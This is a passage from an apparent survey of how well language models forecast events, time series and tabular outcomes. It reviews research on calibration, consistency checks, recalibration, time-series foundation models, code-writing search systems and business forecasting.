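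*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives more direct evidence that calibration depends on the type of question. Its model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions generated from DBnomics, a collection of public statistics.

In football, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in live forecasts made a day before each match. That result is for the average of seven models, so opposite errors in individual models could have cancelled out. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models on 104 matches and found that they made similar predictions but differed sharply in calibration.

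The models in *LLM-SoccerArena* also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. Their favoured result was correct in 49.8% of matches in the lowest confidence group and 73.1% in the highest. A rating like this can help someone decide which forecasts to check, even if it isn't a calibrated probability.

Forecasts generally become more accurate as an event approaches. Yang and colleagues found that some leading models beat the market well before an event resolved but fell behind it in the last hours, when prices reflected news faster than the models did. Overconfidence may be a larger problem at longer range. *LEAP* (2026) found that models forecasting in a single pass put too much probability on one option. Its method of assessing pieces of evidence separately had a larger advantage over single-pass forecasting at 60 days ahead than at 7.

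Nel concludes that more reasoning makes calibration worse, but the evidence is mainly GPT-5.2's faulty ECE. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that more reasoning generally improved calibration across 15 models. Its 200 questions were multiple-choice with known answers, so the effect on forecasts of events remains unclear.

### Checks that need no outcomes

Researchers can spot some errors before the outcome is known, because the forecasts break the rules of probability. They check that rewording a question doesn't change the forecast, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and that the model doesn't rate a narrower event as more likely than a broader one that includes it. A model fails the last check if it gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%.

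Anyone who bets at inconsistent probabilities can be made to lose money whatever happens, through a set of bets called a Dutch book. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, and will buy contracts at those prices. A trader can sell the forecaster both contracts for 110 cents and pay out 100 cents on whichever one wins, so the forecaster loses 10 cents either way.

In 2024, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* used ten checks to test whether models' probabilities for related questions were consistent. It counted a failure when the inconsistency was at least as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on opposites, 56% of those on reworded questions and 27% of those comparing narrower events with broader ones.

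More consistent models tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the link depended on the consistency check and the set of questions. The correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score reached 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities. For the check on opposites, it was 0.60 on questions from forecasting sites and −0.36 on questions written from news articles. Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy a consistency rule did not reliably make them more accurate.

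#### Newer models still fail

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with web search on ForecastBench questions. The model's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 28 percentage points on market questions and 13 on dataset questions.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against inconsistent probabilities from each of 15 models. The models estimated the probabilities of 14 overlapping events about a stock's next-day return, such as "the return is above zero". The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for gpt-oss-120b to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, so two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly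 in consistency. Still, the more consistent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

Andrews and Sarkar found that adding irrelevant remarks to the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made gpt-oss-120b less consistent. Most of these remarks significantly increased the guaranteed profit, some about tenfold. Averaging repeated answers helped little, because 95% of the answers were the same on all five runs. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed almost all the inconsistency. This may be why Yang and colleagues found most models logically consistent, since Prophet Arena has each model forecast all the outcomes of an event.

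#### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

The simplest repair is to change the forecasts just enough to satisfy the rules. In the election example, both probabilities would become 45%. But if the 40% was right, this makes that forecast worse. Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned a small model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in narrower-than-broader violations |
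|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest change that obeys the rules | −2.8% | −100% |

Without the reasoning, the fine-tuned model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from combining evidence that GPT-5.1 had found while answering separate questions. Someone without a fine-tuned model can still run a simple test by also asking for the probability that the event won't happen. If the two probabilities add up to 130% instead of 100%, neither can be taken at face value.

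### Recalibration

If a model's errors follow a pattern, a formula can correct them. The usual method, Platt scaling, works on the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The corrected probability p′ comes from

logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b.

Software chooses the a and b that would have given the best log score on past forecasts.

If events forecast at 90% happen only 75% of the time, the stated odds are 9 to 1 but the true odds are 3 to 1. Since 3 is the square root of 9, setting a = 0.5 and b = 0 corrects the forecast. A forecast of 95% has odds of 19 to 1, and the square root of 19 is about 4.4, so the corrected forecast is about 81%. Values of a below 1 correct overconfidence by pulling forecasts towards 50%, and values above 1 correct excessive caution by pushing them away from it.

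The other number, b, corrects a general lean towards "yes" or "no" by multiplying all the odds by the same amount. With a = 1 and b = −1.1, the odds fall to a third, which turns 90% into 75%, as a = 0.5 does. But it turns 10% into 4%, while a = 0.5 turns it into 25%. Fitting the formula therefore requires past forecasts at both ends of the scale. The sign of b also depends on the question's wording, because a lean towards "yes" on "Will the delivery be late?" becomes a lean towards "no" on "Will it be on time?"

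*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) gives an extreme example of such a lean. A leading model estimated its own chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Setting a = 1 and b = −2.64 turns 62% into 10% and also brings the other forecasts much closer to the results.

| Average stated chance | After correction | Solved |
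|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 7% | 2 of 42 |
| 62.1% | 10% | 1 of 19 |
| 72.4% | 16% | 3 of 17 |
| 82.5% | 25% | 3 of 8 |
| 90.0% | 39% | 0 of 1 |

The correction worked because the model ranked the conjectures fairly well (AUROC 0.714). It was tested on the same cases used to make it, so it would probably do worse on new conjectures.

Recalibration doesn't change how a model ranks events by probability. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Platt scaling cut Claude Sonnet 4's ECE from 0.104 to 0.034 and its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129, but its AUROC stayed at 0.723. The human forecasts in the comparison had an AUROC of 0.958 and a Brier score of 0.061, and no choice of the scaling parameters a and b could close that gap.

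#### How many past cases are needed

A few dozen cases are too few to reliably distinguish a real calibration error from chance. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a correction for market prices, fitted to 178 resolved Polymarket contracts grouped into ten price ranges. The largest gap between price and outcome was among 33 contracts priced at about 25%, of which 12% paid out. That gap is 1.7 standard errors, and chance could easily produce one that large among ten ranges.

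Platt scaling needs fewer cases than correcting each range separately, because it estimates only two numbers. In the earlier example, suppose half the past forecasts were 90% and half were 10%, and the true frequencies were 75% and 25%. With 100 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for a would run from about 0.3 to 0.7, so a stated 95% could be corrected to anything from 70% to 89%. With 400 cases, that range would narrow to 76–85%. Several hundred resolved forecasts are therefore a reasonable minimum for a correction that matters. More are needed if many questions depend on the same event, or if most forecasts are close to 50%, because such forecasts provide little information about a.

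The cases used to test the correction should also be separate from those used to fit it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* acknowledges that its recalibration results may be optimistic, because the fitting data could still include forecasts of the test questions made on other dates.

#### Why a correction stops working

A correction is based on one system's past errors on one kind of question. Yuan and colleagues borrowed the value a = √3 (about 1.73) from Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, which had been too cautious. This value turns a forecast of 80% into 92%. When they applied it to their own GPT-5.1 forecasts, the Brier score got 1.7% worse. A company's correction could also make its forecasts worse after an update to the underlying model.

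New kinds of question can also make the fitted values wrong. If a model is overconfident on one source and underconfident on another, a single value of a will fit neither, and the best value will change with the mix of sources. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also tests a separate b for each source, which helps when the sources differ in their lean towards "yes" but not when they need different values of a. Even if the model and the kinds of question stay the same, b can become outdated when the events being forecast become more common, as late deliveries do during a strike.

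### Questions that benchmarks hardly cover

Ordinary benchmarks reveal little about rare events or about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using computer simulations. They pause a simulated world, give the model a written report on it, and then run the world forward about 1,000 times. If an event happens in 20 of 1,000 runs, its true probability is about 2%. They tested 24 models, mostly at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results may understate what the models can do.

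#### Conditional questions

The Forecasting Research Institute had already found models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The simulations suggest that the difficulty is in judging how far a new fact should move a forecast. In the strategy game Freeciv, Lee, Merrill and colleagues asked models for a forecast, revealed a true fact about the next part of the game, and asked again. When the fact made a clear difference, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

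Deciding whether to act requires a causal forecast, which is even harder. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes because a bad economy helps them win, even if their victory does no harm.

Lee, Merrill and colleagues tested causal forecasts with a simulated epidemic, in which part of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers forecast infections better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, but that baseline was easy to beat. Without vaccination, only 7 of the 24 models beat a forecast from a standard set of epidemic equations.

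#### Rare events

In a city simulator, 940 questions were about events, such as disasters, that had a true probability of 5% or less. The average true probability was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of questions. If a forecaster knows only the average risk, their forecasts will always look too high on events chosen because they are unlikely. Grouping real questions by forecast instead can show the opposite error, with forecasts that are too low. In Nel's test, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 events an average chance of 5%, and 19% of them happened. Neither result supports taking a stated 2% literally.

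Checking very low probabilities against real events takes a lot of data. Suppose a model gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance, and none of them happens. The same result would occur about 5% of the time even if the true chance of each event were 3%.

#### Horizons of years

Nobody can yet measure the calibration of current models over five or ten years, and by the time the outcomes are known, the models will be obsolete. Simulations offer some indirect evidence. In the benchmark's first paper, *ForecastBench-Sim* by Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), the average Brier score of nine models rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. In the later study, models gave figures that outcomes should have exceeded only 25% of the time. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded them 56% of the time. The models made the same kind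 of error when forecasting historical measles cases in the United States.

Consistency checks can reveal some bad long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* includes 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked gpt-oss-120b about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit from betting against its inconsistent forecasts was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, compared with 0.2 cents for the next day, and it did not rise steadily as the forecast date moved further away.

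#### Outcomes that the forecast can influence

Some forecasts change the outcome they predict. Suppose a delivery has an 80% chance of being late if nobody acts and a 30% chance if the company expedites it. The company expedites whenever the forecast chance of lateness is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then lowers the true chance to 30%, and any other forecast leaves it at 80%, so no forecast can match the true chance.

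There is little direct evidence on whether language models' probabilities can be taken at face value. The nearest human evidence is *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), which studied prediction markets on whether people would achieve their own goals. The markets overestimated how often people succeeded. Correcting the prices barely helped. One correction improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.139, a difference that could be due to chance. The main problem was that the prices did not distinguish well between people who would succeed and those who would fail.

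For the delivery, the company can ask for two forecasts, one if it expedites and one if it doesn't. Both can be correct, and the company needs to know how much they differ. But these are causal questions, and past records are poor evidence for answering them if the company has always expedited the deliveries that looked most likely to be late.

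## Predicting from number series and tables

Most prediction in organisations differs from answering a forecast question. A retailer wants next week's sales for 10,000 products, and a hospital wants a readmission risk for every patient it discharges. Both have many past cases to learn from, so a language model is worth using only if it improves on the predictions of a simple statistical method.

The simplest statistical method for a series is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. For example, it uses last Tuesday's sales as the forecast for next Tuesday. Exponential smoothing keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent values. If the average is 100, today's sales are 120 and new data get a weight of 0.3, the new average is 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 100 = 106. ARIMA, another standard method, predicts each value from recent values and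 recent forecast errors.

Forecasts of quantities also need a different score from forecasts of yes-or-no events. A common one is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = average absolute error of the forecasts / average absolute error of naive forecasts on the past data.

If a shop's forecasts miss by 8 units on average, and seasonal naive forecasts missed by 10 in the past, the MASE is 0.8 (lower is better).

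### Writing numbers as text

A language model can continue a series of numbers written as digits. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible futures. Their median can serve as the forecast, and their spread shows the uncertainty.

In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 could predict number series as well as or better than purpose-built models trained on the data in question. They attribute this to the language models' tendency to produce simple, repetitive continuations, which suits series with seasonal patterns.

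The results depended on how a model divides numbers into tokens. A model might treat 480 as one token but split 1480 into 148 and 0, which hides the digits the two numbers share. Gruver and colleagues found that GPT-4 could do worse than GPT-3, partly because of how it tokenizes numbers and partly because its uncertainty was poorly calibrated.

The leading language models of 2026 are still weak forecasters when given only the numbers. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and both had larger overall errors than every specialised time-series model in the comparison. Compared with the seasonal naive forecast's, GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 15% lower at short horizons, but 7.1% higher at medium horizons and 4.9% higher at long ones.

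### Building a language model into a forecasting method

Some methods use a language model as a component instead. Software cuts the series into short segments called patches and converts each one into the internal format the model uses for words. The model processes the patches, and a final layer turns its output into a forecast. The developers hope that a model trained to follow the order of words will also follow the order of values well.

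In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models improve forecasts by removing them from three popular methods built on GPT-2 or LLaMA. They made three simpler versions of each method. One had no language model, and the other two replaced it with a single small component trained from scratch. They used 13 datasets and two error measures, which gave 26 comparisons per method.

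| Method | Comparisons in which a simpler version was best |
|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 26 of 26 |
| CALF | 22 of 26 |
| OneFitsAll | 19 of 26 |

These counts somewhat favour the simpler versions because there were three of them. If all four versions were equally good, one of those three would come first in about 19 or 20 of the 26 comparisons by chance. The OneFitsAll result therefore suggests that the language model made no difference rather than doing harm. But even the version that removed the language model without replacing it had a lower mean absolute error than Time-LLM on 8 of the 13 datasets, and than CALF on 10. The simpler versions also needed up to a thousand times less computing time.

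Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that such tests were too small because each model learned from only one dataset. They trained GPT-2-based forecasters on 55 datasets together, then tested them on ten datasets from the same collection and seven new ones. They compared the full forecaster with one version whose language model had random weights and another that had no language model.

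When the developers kept GPT-2's weights fixed, the full forecaster had the lowest error on 6 of the 10 familiar datasets and 6 of the 7 new ones. The random version could not learn and always came last, so the meaningful comparison was with the version that had no language model. If those two were equally good, the full forecaster would do better on 12 or more of the 17 datasets about 7% of the time. When GPT-2 could keep learning, the full forecaster had the lowest error on 7 of the 10 familiar datasets and 5 of the 7 new ones, and both other versions were serious alternatives. Together, the results are fair evidence that language training can help with unfamiliar kinds of series if the forecaster also learns from enough different data.

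Xu and colleagues call the overall evidence mixed. They point out that a study must keep data preparation and tuning the same when it removes the language model, or it compares two different systems. For practical use, it matters more whether these hybrids beat models trained on number series from the start. Qiu and colleagues' forecasters beat three such models on five of the seven new datasets, but those were early models whose successors are much stronger.

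### Models trained on number series

A time-series foundation model uses the same kind of neural network as a language model but learns from number series instead of text. It can forecast a series it has never seen without further training. Amazon's Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters, a small fraction of a leading language model's size. For each future date, it gives a set of quantiles. The 90% quantile for sales, for example, is the figure that sales should stay below 90% of the time. The model can also use related series and known future events, such as holidays or planned promotions.

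In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) tested the model of that name on fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks in fields such as energy, retail and healthcare. A model's win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons with other models that it wins. The table shows how far Chronos-2's win rate exceeded that of the best method of each type, with forecast error measured by mean absolute scaled error (MASE).

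| Best method of its type | Chronos-2's lead in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Combination of statistical methods | 41.6 |
| Neural network trained on each task (TFT) | 39.9 |
| Gradient-boosted trees (CatBoost) | 33.9 |
| Other time-series foundation model (TiRex) | 9.0 |

Win rates count how often a model wins, regardless of the margin. Chronos-2's average improvement on the seasonal naive forecast was 11.8 percentage points larger than CatBoost's and 5.2 points larger than that of TimesFM-2.5, a Google model. About 4 points of Chronos-2's improvement came from using related series and known future information, so most of its lead over TimesFM-2.5 probably came from this extra information rather than from extending a single series better.

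Chronos-2 forecasts 100 series in 0.8 seconds on a mid-range graphics processor. In *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 at its high reasoning setting took 270 seconds to forecast one series. At these speeds, forecasting the retailer's 10,000 products in sequence would take Chronos-2 80 seconds and Claude about a month.

Google released a stronger successor, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, report that it ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks, including fev-bench. In their example, a shop plans promotions for certain days of the coming month. The model learns from past promotions how much they raise sales, and adds about 20% to its forecast for each planned day. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), who work outside Google, compared models across eight features, such as trend and seasonality. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, they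 report that TimesFM-3 was the most accurate model, ranking first on at least five of the eight features in every set of tests.

#### Do these models replace ARIMA?

Public benchmarks may overstate how well foundation models forecast, because the models may have trained on the test data. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a review of 401 datasets used to test such models. Only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data.

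Ebrahim and El-Kotory avoided this problem by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes. They gave TimesFM-3 and several classical methods between 24 and 200 past values and had them predict the next 12. Neither approach was best overall, but TimesFM-3 was the safer choice. Its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for any combination of process and length, while every classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best in at least one such combination.

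Classical methods failed worst on short histories. With only two years of monthly data, automatic ARIMA often failed to detect the seasonal pattern. With four or more years of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, it was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3, though this is close to an ideal case for ARIMA because the data came from the kind of formula it fits.

TimesFM-3 had no advantage over simple benchmarks on products that sell only occasionally. It also wrongly forecast a decline 25 to 48 steps ahead for a series that levelled off after growing. The four other foundation models lacked its protection against large errors even at short horizons, so the finding doesn't extend to Chronos-2.

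The study also included 101 real economic series with values from after the models' documented training data. On these series, TimesFM-3 and the classical methods did not differ significantly in performance. For an organisation with long, regular data histories, this result is a better guide than a public leaderboard, and it suggests that replacing a working ARIMA model may bring little benefit. Google licenses TimesFM-3's weights for non-commercial use only, though it planned to offer the model through its BigQuery data service.

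### When text improves a numerical forecast

A language model can use a written notice that a cash machine will be closed next week, while a numerical model can use that information only if someone converts it into a form the model can process. *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) introduces 71 forecasting tasks in which the text contains essential information like this. In the cash machine task, the text announces the closure, so the correct forecast for those days is zero withdrawals.

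The table shows some of the results, where a lower score is better. The score measures the error of the whole range of forecasts, with extra weight on the period the text concerns and a penalty for values the text rules out.

| Method | Uses the text | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 0.159 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.274 |
| Chronos (first generation) | No | 0.326 |
| ARIMA | No | 0.475 |

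The text reduced Llama's error by 67.1%, which implies an error of about 0.48 without the text, no better than ARIMA's. Llama's advantage therefore came from the text, not from better use of the numbers.

GPT-4o had a slightly better average rank than Llama but a much worse average error, because a few of its forecasts were far off. Some missed by more than five times the range of the true values, including one in a task whose text used scientific notation. A simple check on the size of each forecast would catch many such errors.

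Williams and colleagues wrote the texts by hand to make them useful, and in some tasks they changed the numbers to match. The benchmark therefore shows that language models can use a relevant notice, but it doesn't measure how often a company has one. If there is only one closure, an employee can set the forecast to zero. A language model is more useful when hundreds of notices arrive in different formats.

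Newer models also benefit from information about events. In *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, structured descriptions of how events affect the series cut the overall error of GPT-5.6 Sol by 40.7% and that of Claude Opus 4.8 by 29.6%. Both then did about as well as the time-series models or better. The reduction for GPT-5.6 Sol was 51% at short horizons but only 25% at long ones. Given the same descriptions, a system that could also use tools beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.6% at short horizons and 22.9% at long ones. In practice, someone first has to work out the effects and describe them.

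#### Finding the right text

The benefit largely disappears if the system has to find the text itself. In *Dr-CiK*, Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026) hid the useful information for 279 forecasting tasks among over 10,000 documents. Most of the other documents were distractors, such as reports about the wrong place or period. Most research agents found less than 5% of the useful evidence, and more than 70% of their citations pointed to distractors. Some forecasts were worse with the retrieved text than without it.

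A company's own files would probably be easier to search than the study's, because Tang and colleagues split the evidence across several documents and wrote the distractors to mislead. Still, the result is a good reason to give an agent documents chosen in advance, such as a calendar of closures, instead of access to everything.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*, found on 14 tasks that text helped most when it added information missing from the numbers, the language model was strong and the numerical model was comparatively weak. For example, a report that sales rose last month adds little to a model that already has last month's sales.

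#### Combining a language model with a numerical model

Another option is to let the language model read the text and leave the final forecast to a numerical model. Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *TSFM Meets LLM*, do this with a small Qwen model and Chronos-2. The Qwen model reads the history and the text and makes several rough forecasts. Chronos-2 then receives their median and a measure of how much they disagree:

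disagreement at each future date = variance of the rough forecasts / variance of the past values.

If the text clearly announces a closure, the rough forecasts should all be near zero for those days, so they differ little. Ram and colleagues train Chronos-2 to rely more on the rough forecasts when they agree. The combination reduced the mean absolute error by up to 12% compared with the best time-series models and language models such as GPT-4o, though the typical gain is smaller.

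Forecasting the effect of a planned event doesn't always require a language model. If the history includes earlier closures, a column with 1 for closed days and 0 for open ones gives Chronos-2 or TimesFM-3 the same information. The language model is more useful for an event that has never happened, because the numerical model has no past example to learn from.

### Predicting from rows of a table

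A language model can also make a prediction from a table row written out as sentences. In *TabLLM* (2022), a row might become "The age is 42. The occupation is nurse. The weekly hours are 38", followed by a question such as whether this person earns more than $50,000 a year. Developers can use the model without training it on the task (zero-shot) or fine-tune it on labelled examples, which are rows with known answers.

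A language model can be useful with few labelled examples because its training text already contains relevant information about the columns, such as that people with more education tend to earn more. Gradient-boosted trees have to learn this from the examples, and 16 examples are hardly enough to show which of 30 columns matter. On the income data, the columns that most influenced TabLLM's predictions without any labelled examples were much the same as the most important columns in a logistic regression trained on all the data.

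On six of the study's datasets, TabLLM's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.82 with no examples and from 0.70 to 1.00 with the full training set. The smallest set of examples raised the score on one dataset from 0.54 to 0.76. On another, even the full training set raised it only from 0.61 to 0.70, perhaps because the columns contained little information about the outcome.

This early advantage shrinks with more examples, because gradient-boosted trees can then learn the weights from the data. The trees also cost far less to run. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude Opus 4.6 classified rows worse than decades-old methods, which suggests that a stronger language model doesn't remove the problem.

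Table foundation models are a third option. The best known, TabPFN, was trained on a very large number of artificial tables. It takes the labelled rows and the new rows together and predicts the missing answers in one pass, without training on the user's table. In 2025 its developers reported that it beat gradient-boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN is therefore a sensible first choice for small tables, but gradient-boosted trees train quickly enough that it is usually worth trying both. On much larger tables, the trees remain the safer starting point.

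Table models are less suitable for number series. In a benchmark designed to exclude leaked data, *TS-ICL* (2026), a model built for time series, significantly outperformed TabPFN and a similar table model, TabICL.

### Language models that write the forecasting code

A language model can also write a statistical model to make the predictions, instead of making them itself. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which automates this. The language model writes a program, and the system runs it on past data and scores its forecasts. The system then picks an earlier program to improve, favouring those with high scores but sometimes returning to ones it has rarely tried. The language model rewrites that program, and the cycle repeats hundreds of times.

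The programs ERA writes often use familiar methods. For GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 28 collections of time series, ERA wrote a separate program for each dataset, and most relied on gradient boosting or on combinations of simpler models. Together, the programs beat every entry on the May 2025 leaderboard. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 did not exist then, so the result doesn't show that ERA would beat them.

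#### Forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions

ERA's best-known forecasting test was on weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories, up to three weeks ahead. The test compared ERA with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ensemble, which combines forecasts from dozens of expert teams. The weighted interval score (WIS) penalises forecast ranges that are wide or miss the outcome, so lower is better. Over the 2024–25 season, ERA averaged 25.9 and the ensemble 29.1, an apparent improvement of 11%.

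Hospitals often correct their figures later, and ERA's backtest used the corrected figures. This temporal leakage gave ERA an unfair advantage over the expert teams, who had to forecast from the figures first reported. For example, if a state first reported 100 admissions for a week and later revised this to 150, the teams had to use 100, but ERA used 150.

*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) grouped the forecasts by how much the latest available figure later changed. A ratio of 1 means ERA and the ensemble had equal errors, and a lower ratio means ERA's errors were smaller.

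| Later revision of the latest figure | ERA's error / ensemble's error |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

ERA had no advantage where the figures had hardly changed. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of its total lead. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains nearly all of the improvement. Some of the smaller gains in the middle rows could be real, but the backtest can't show whether they are.

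A live test has since given much better evidence. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts submitted in real time during the 2025–26 season for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The combined machine-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles, and Bracher and Funk report that they ranked first for all three diseases. The new system combines several models instead of selecting one, so its success doesn't validate the earlier result. It does show that code written by a language model can compete with expert teams at forecasting outcomes that aren't yet known.

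The search needs a reliable score and enough past data, because the system will exploit any flaw in the test. An organisation should therefore keep the final period of data out of the search, and save the figures as they stood on each forecast date.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on the number of past cases and on whether useful information exists only as text. Any method should have to beat the seasonal naive forecast for a series, or the base rate and a simple regression for a table.

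| Available data | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Series with four or more seasonal cycles | ARIMA and exponential smoothing, with a time-series foundation model as a rival |
| Many series with short histories | Time-series foundation model |
| Series affected by planned events that have happened before | Time-series foundation model with a column for the events |
| Series affected by new events described only in text | Language model to estimate the effect, combined with a numerical forecast |
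| Table with no labelled rows, or a few dozen | Language model that reads the rows, with its results checked as outcomes arrive |
| Table with hundreds to about 10,000 labelled rows | TabPFN and gradient-boosted trees |
| Table with more labelled rows | Gradient-boosted trees |
| Valuable, repeated forecast with plenty of past data and a trustworthy score | Any of the numerical methods above, then a language model that writes and tests improvements to the code |

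## Business and finance predictions

There is good evidence on how well language models predict official statistics and the results of listed companies, because anyone can check the predictions against public data. There is much less evidence on the figures most managers need, such as next month's orders or late deliveries from a particular supplier.

### Demand and sales

No published field test from 2026 appears to have used a language model to forecast a company's demand or sales. The nearest evidence concerns transport. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested five language models on six datasets released after their training cutoffs. Three came from June 2026 records of bike-share and bus services, and the other three from scientific experiments. With 100 examples to learn from, the language models had errors equal to 14.8–21.3% of the actual totals. The three best conventional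 machine-learning methods had errors of 18.8–22.3%, so the two approaches were about equally accurate.

The column names probably helped the language models, as with TabLLM. But the models may also have learned the transport services' usual passenger numbers from years of published records. Most retailers have far more than 100 past observations, so the seasonal and time-series methods described earlier are still the place for them to start.

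### Supply disruption

Supply disruptions are rarer than seasonal swings in demand, and their first signs may appear in the news. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b to forecast these disruptions from news articles. All three work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the training method.

The study used a monthly disruption index, calculated from trade data, for 25 countries and 88 types of product. It defined a disruption as a one-month rise of at least one standard deviation of the index's past monthly changes. For example, the index for furniture was 0.53 in October 2025, and the model had to forecast whether it would rise by more than 0.35 in the next month. The model was trained on 4,972 questions from January 2022 to September 2025, with the log score as the reward, and tested on 452 questions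 from the following four months.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Disruptions among its 46 highest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained gpt-oss-120b | 0.0791 | 0.0525 | 16 |
| Always the past rate (14.9%) | 0.0952 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.1203 | 0.1304 | 4 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120b | 0.1433 | 0.1740 | 6 |

Disruptions occurred in 10.4% of the test cases, so 46 cases picked at random would include about five. GPT-5's strongest warnings were therefore no better than random picks. Forecasting 0% every time would have scored 0.104, also better than GPT-5's score. A company that asks a general chatbot for the chance of a rare disruption could easily do better by using the historical rate.

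The trained model clearly improved on that rate, but the study did not compare it with a simple statistical model. The prompt included the index's current and previous values, and a regression on those two numbers might have captured much of the gain. In a published example of its reasoning, the trained model used a bell curve for monthly changes to calculate a chance of 16% or 35%, depending on the average change it assumed. A spreadsheet could do that calculation. The model then took the news into account and answered 30%.

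The 452 questions are also less independent than they look, because they cover the same 113 countries and products in each of four months. One trade dispute could affect dozens of them. Turtel and colleagues collected the news by searching for articles from before each forecast date, but this method can let in information from after that date. All the models received the same articles, but training may have made one of them better at using any such information.

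### Risks that companies disclose

US listed companies must describe their risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they rarely say how likely each one is. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, to estimate these probabilities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote questions from the filings and used later filings to determine the answers. One question was whether the betting company DraftKings would report by 30 June 2025 that a ban had ended its operations in a state.

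On 500 test questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.1979, compared with 0.1986 for GPT-5 and 0.2238 for always forecasting the base rate. The study presents this as a win over GPT-5, but a difference of 0.0007 on 500 questions could easily be chance. The trained model was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.0287 against GPT-5's 0.0812. It can run on a single graphics processor, which matters to a company that can't send its documents to an outside provider.

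The results varied by type of risk. The trained model scored 0.1091 on 41 questions about legal and regulatory events, perhaps only because such events were rare. On 68 questions about revenue and sales, it scored 0.2527, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

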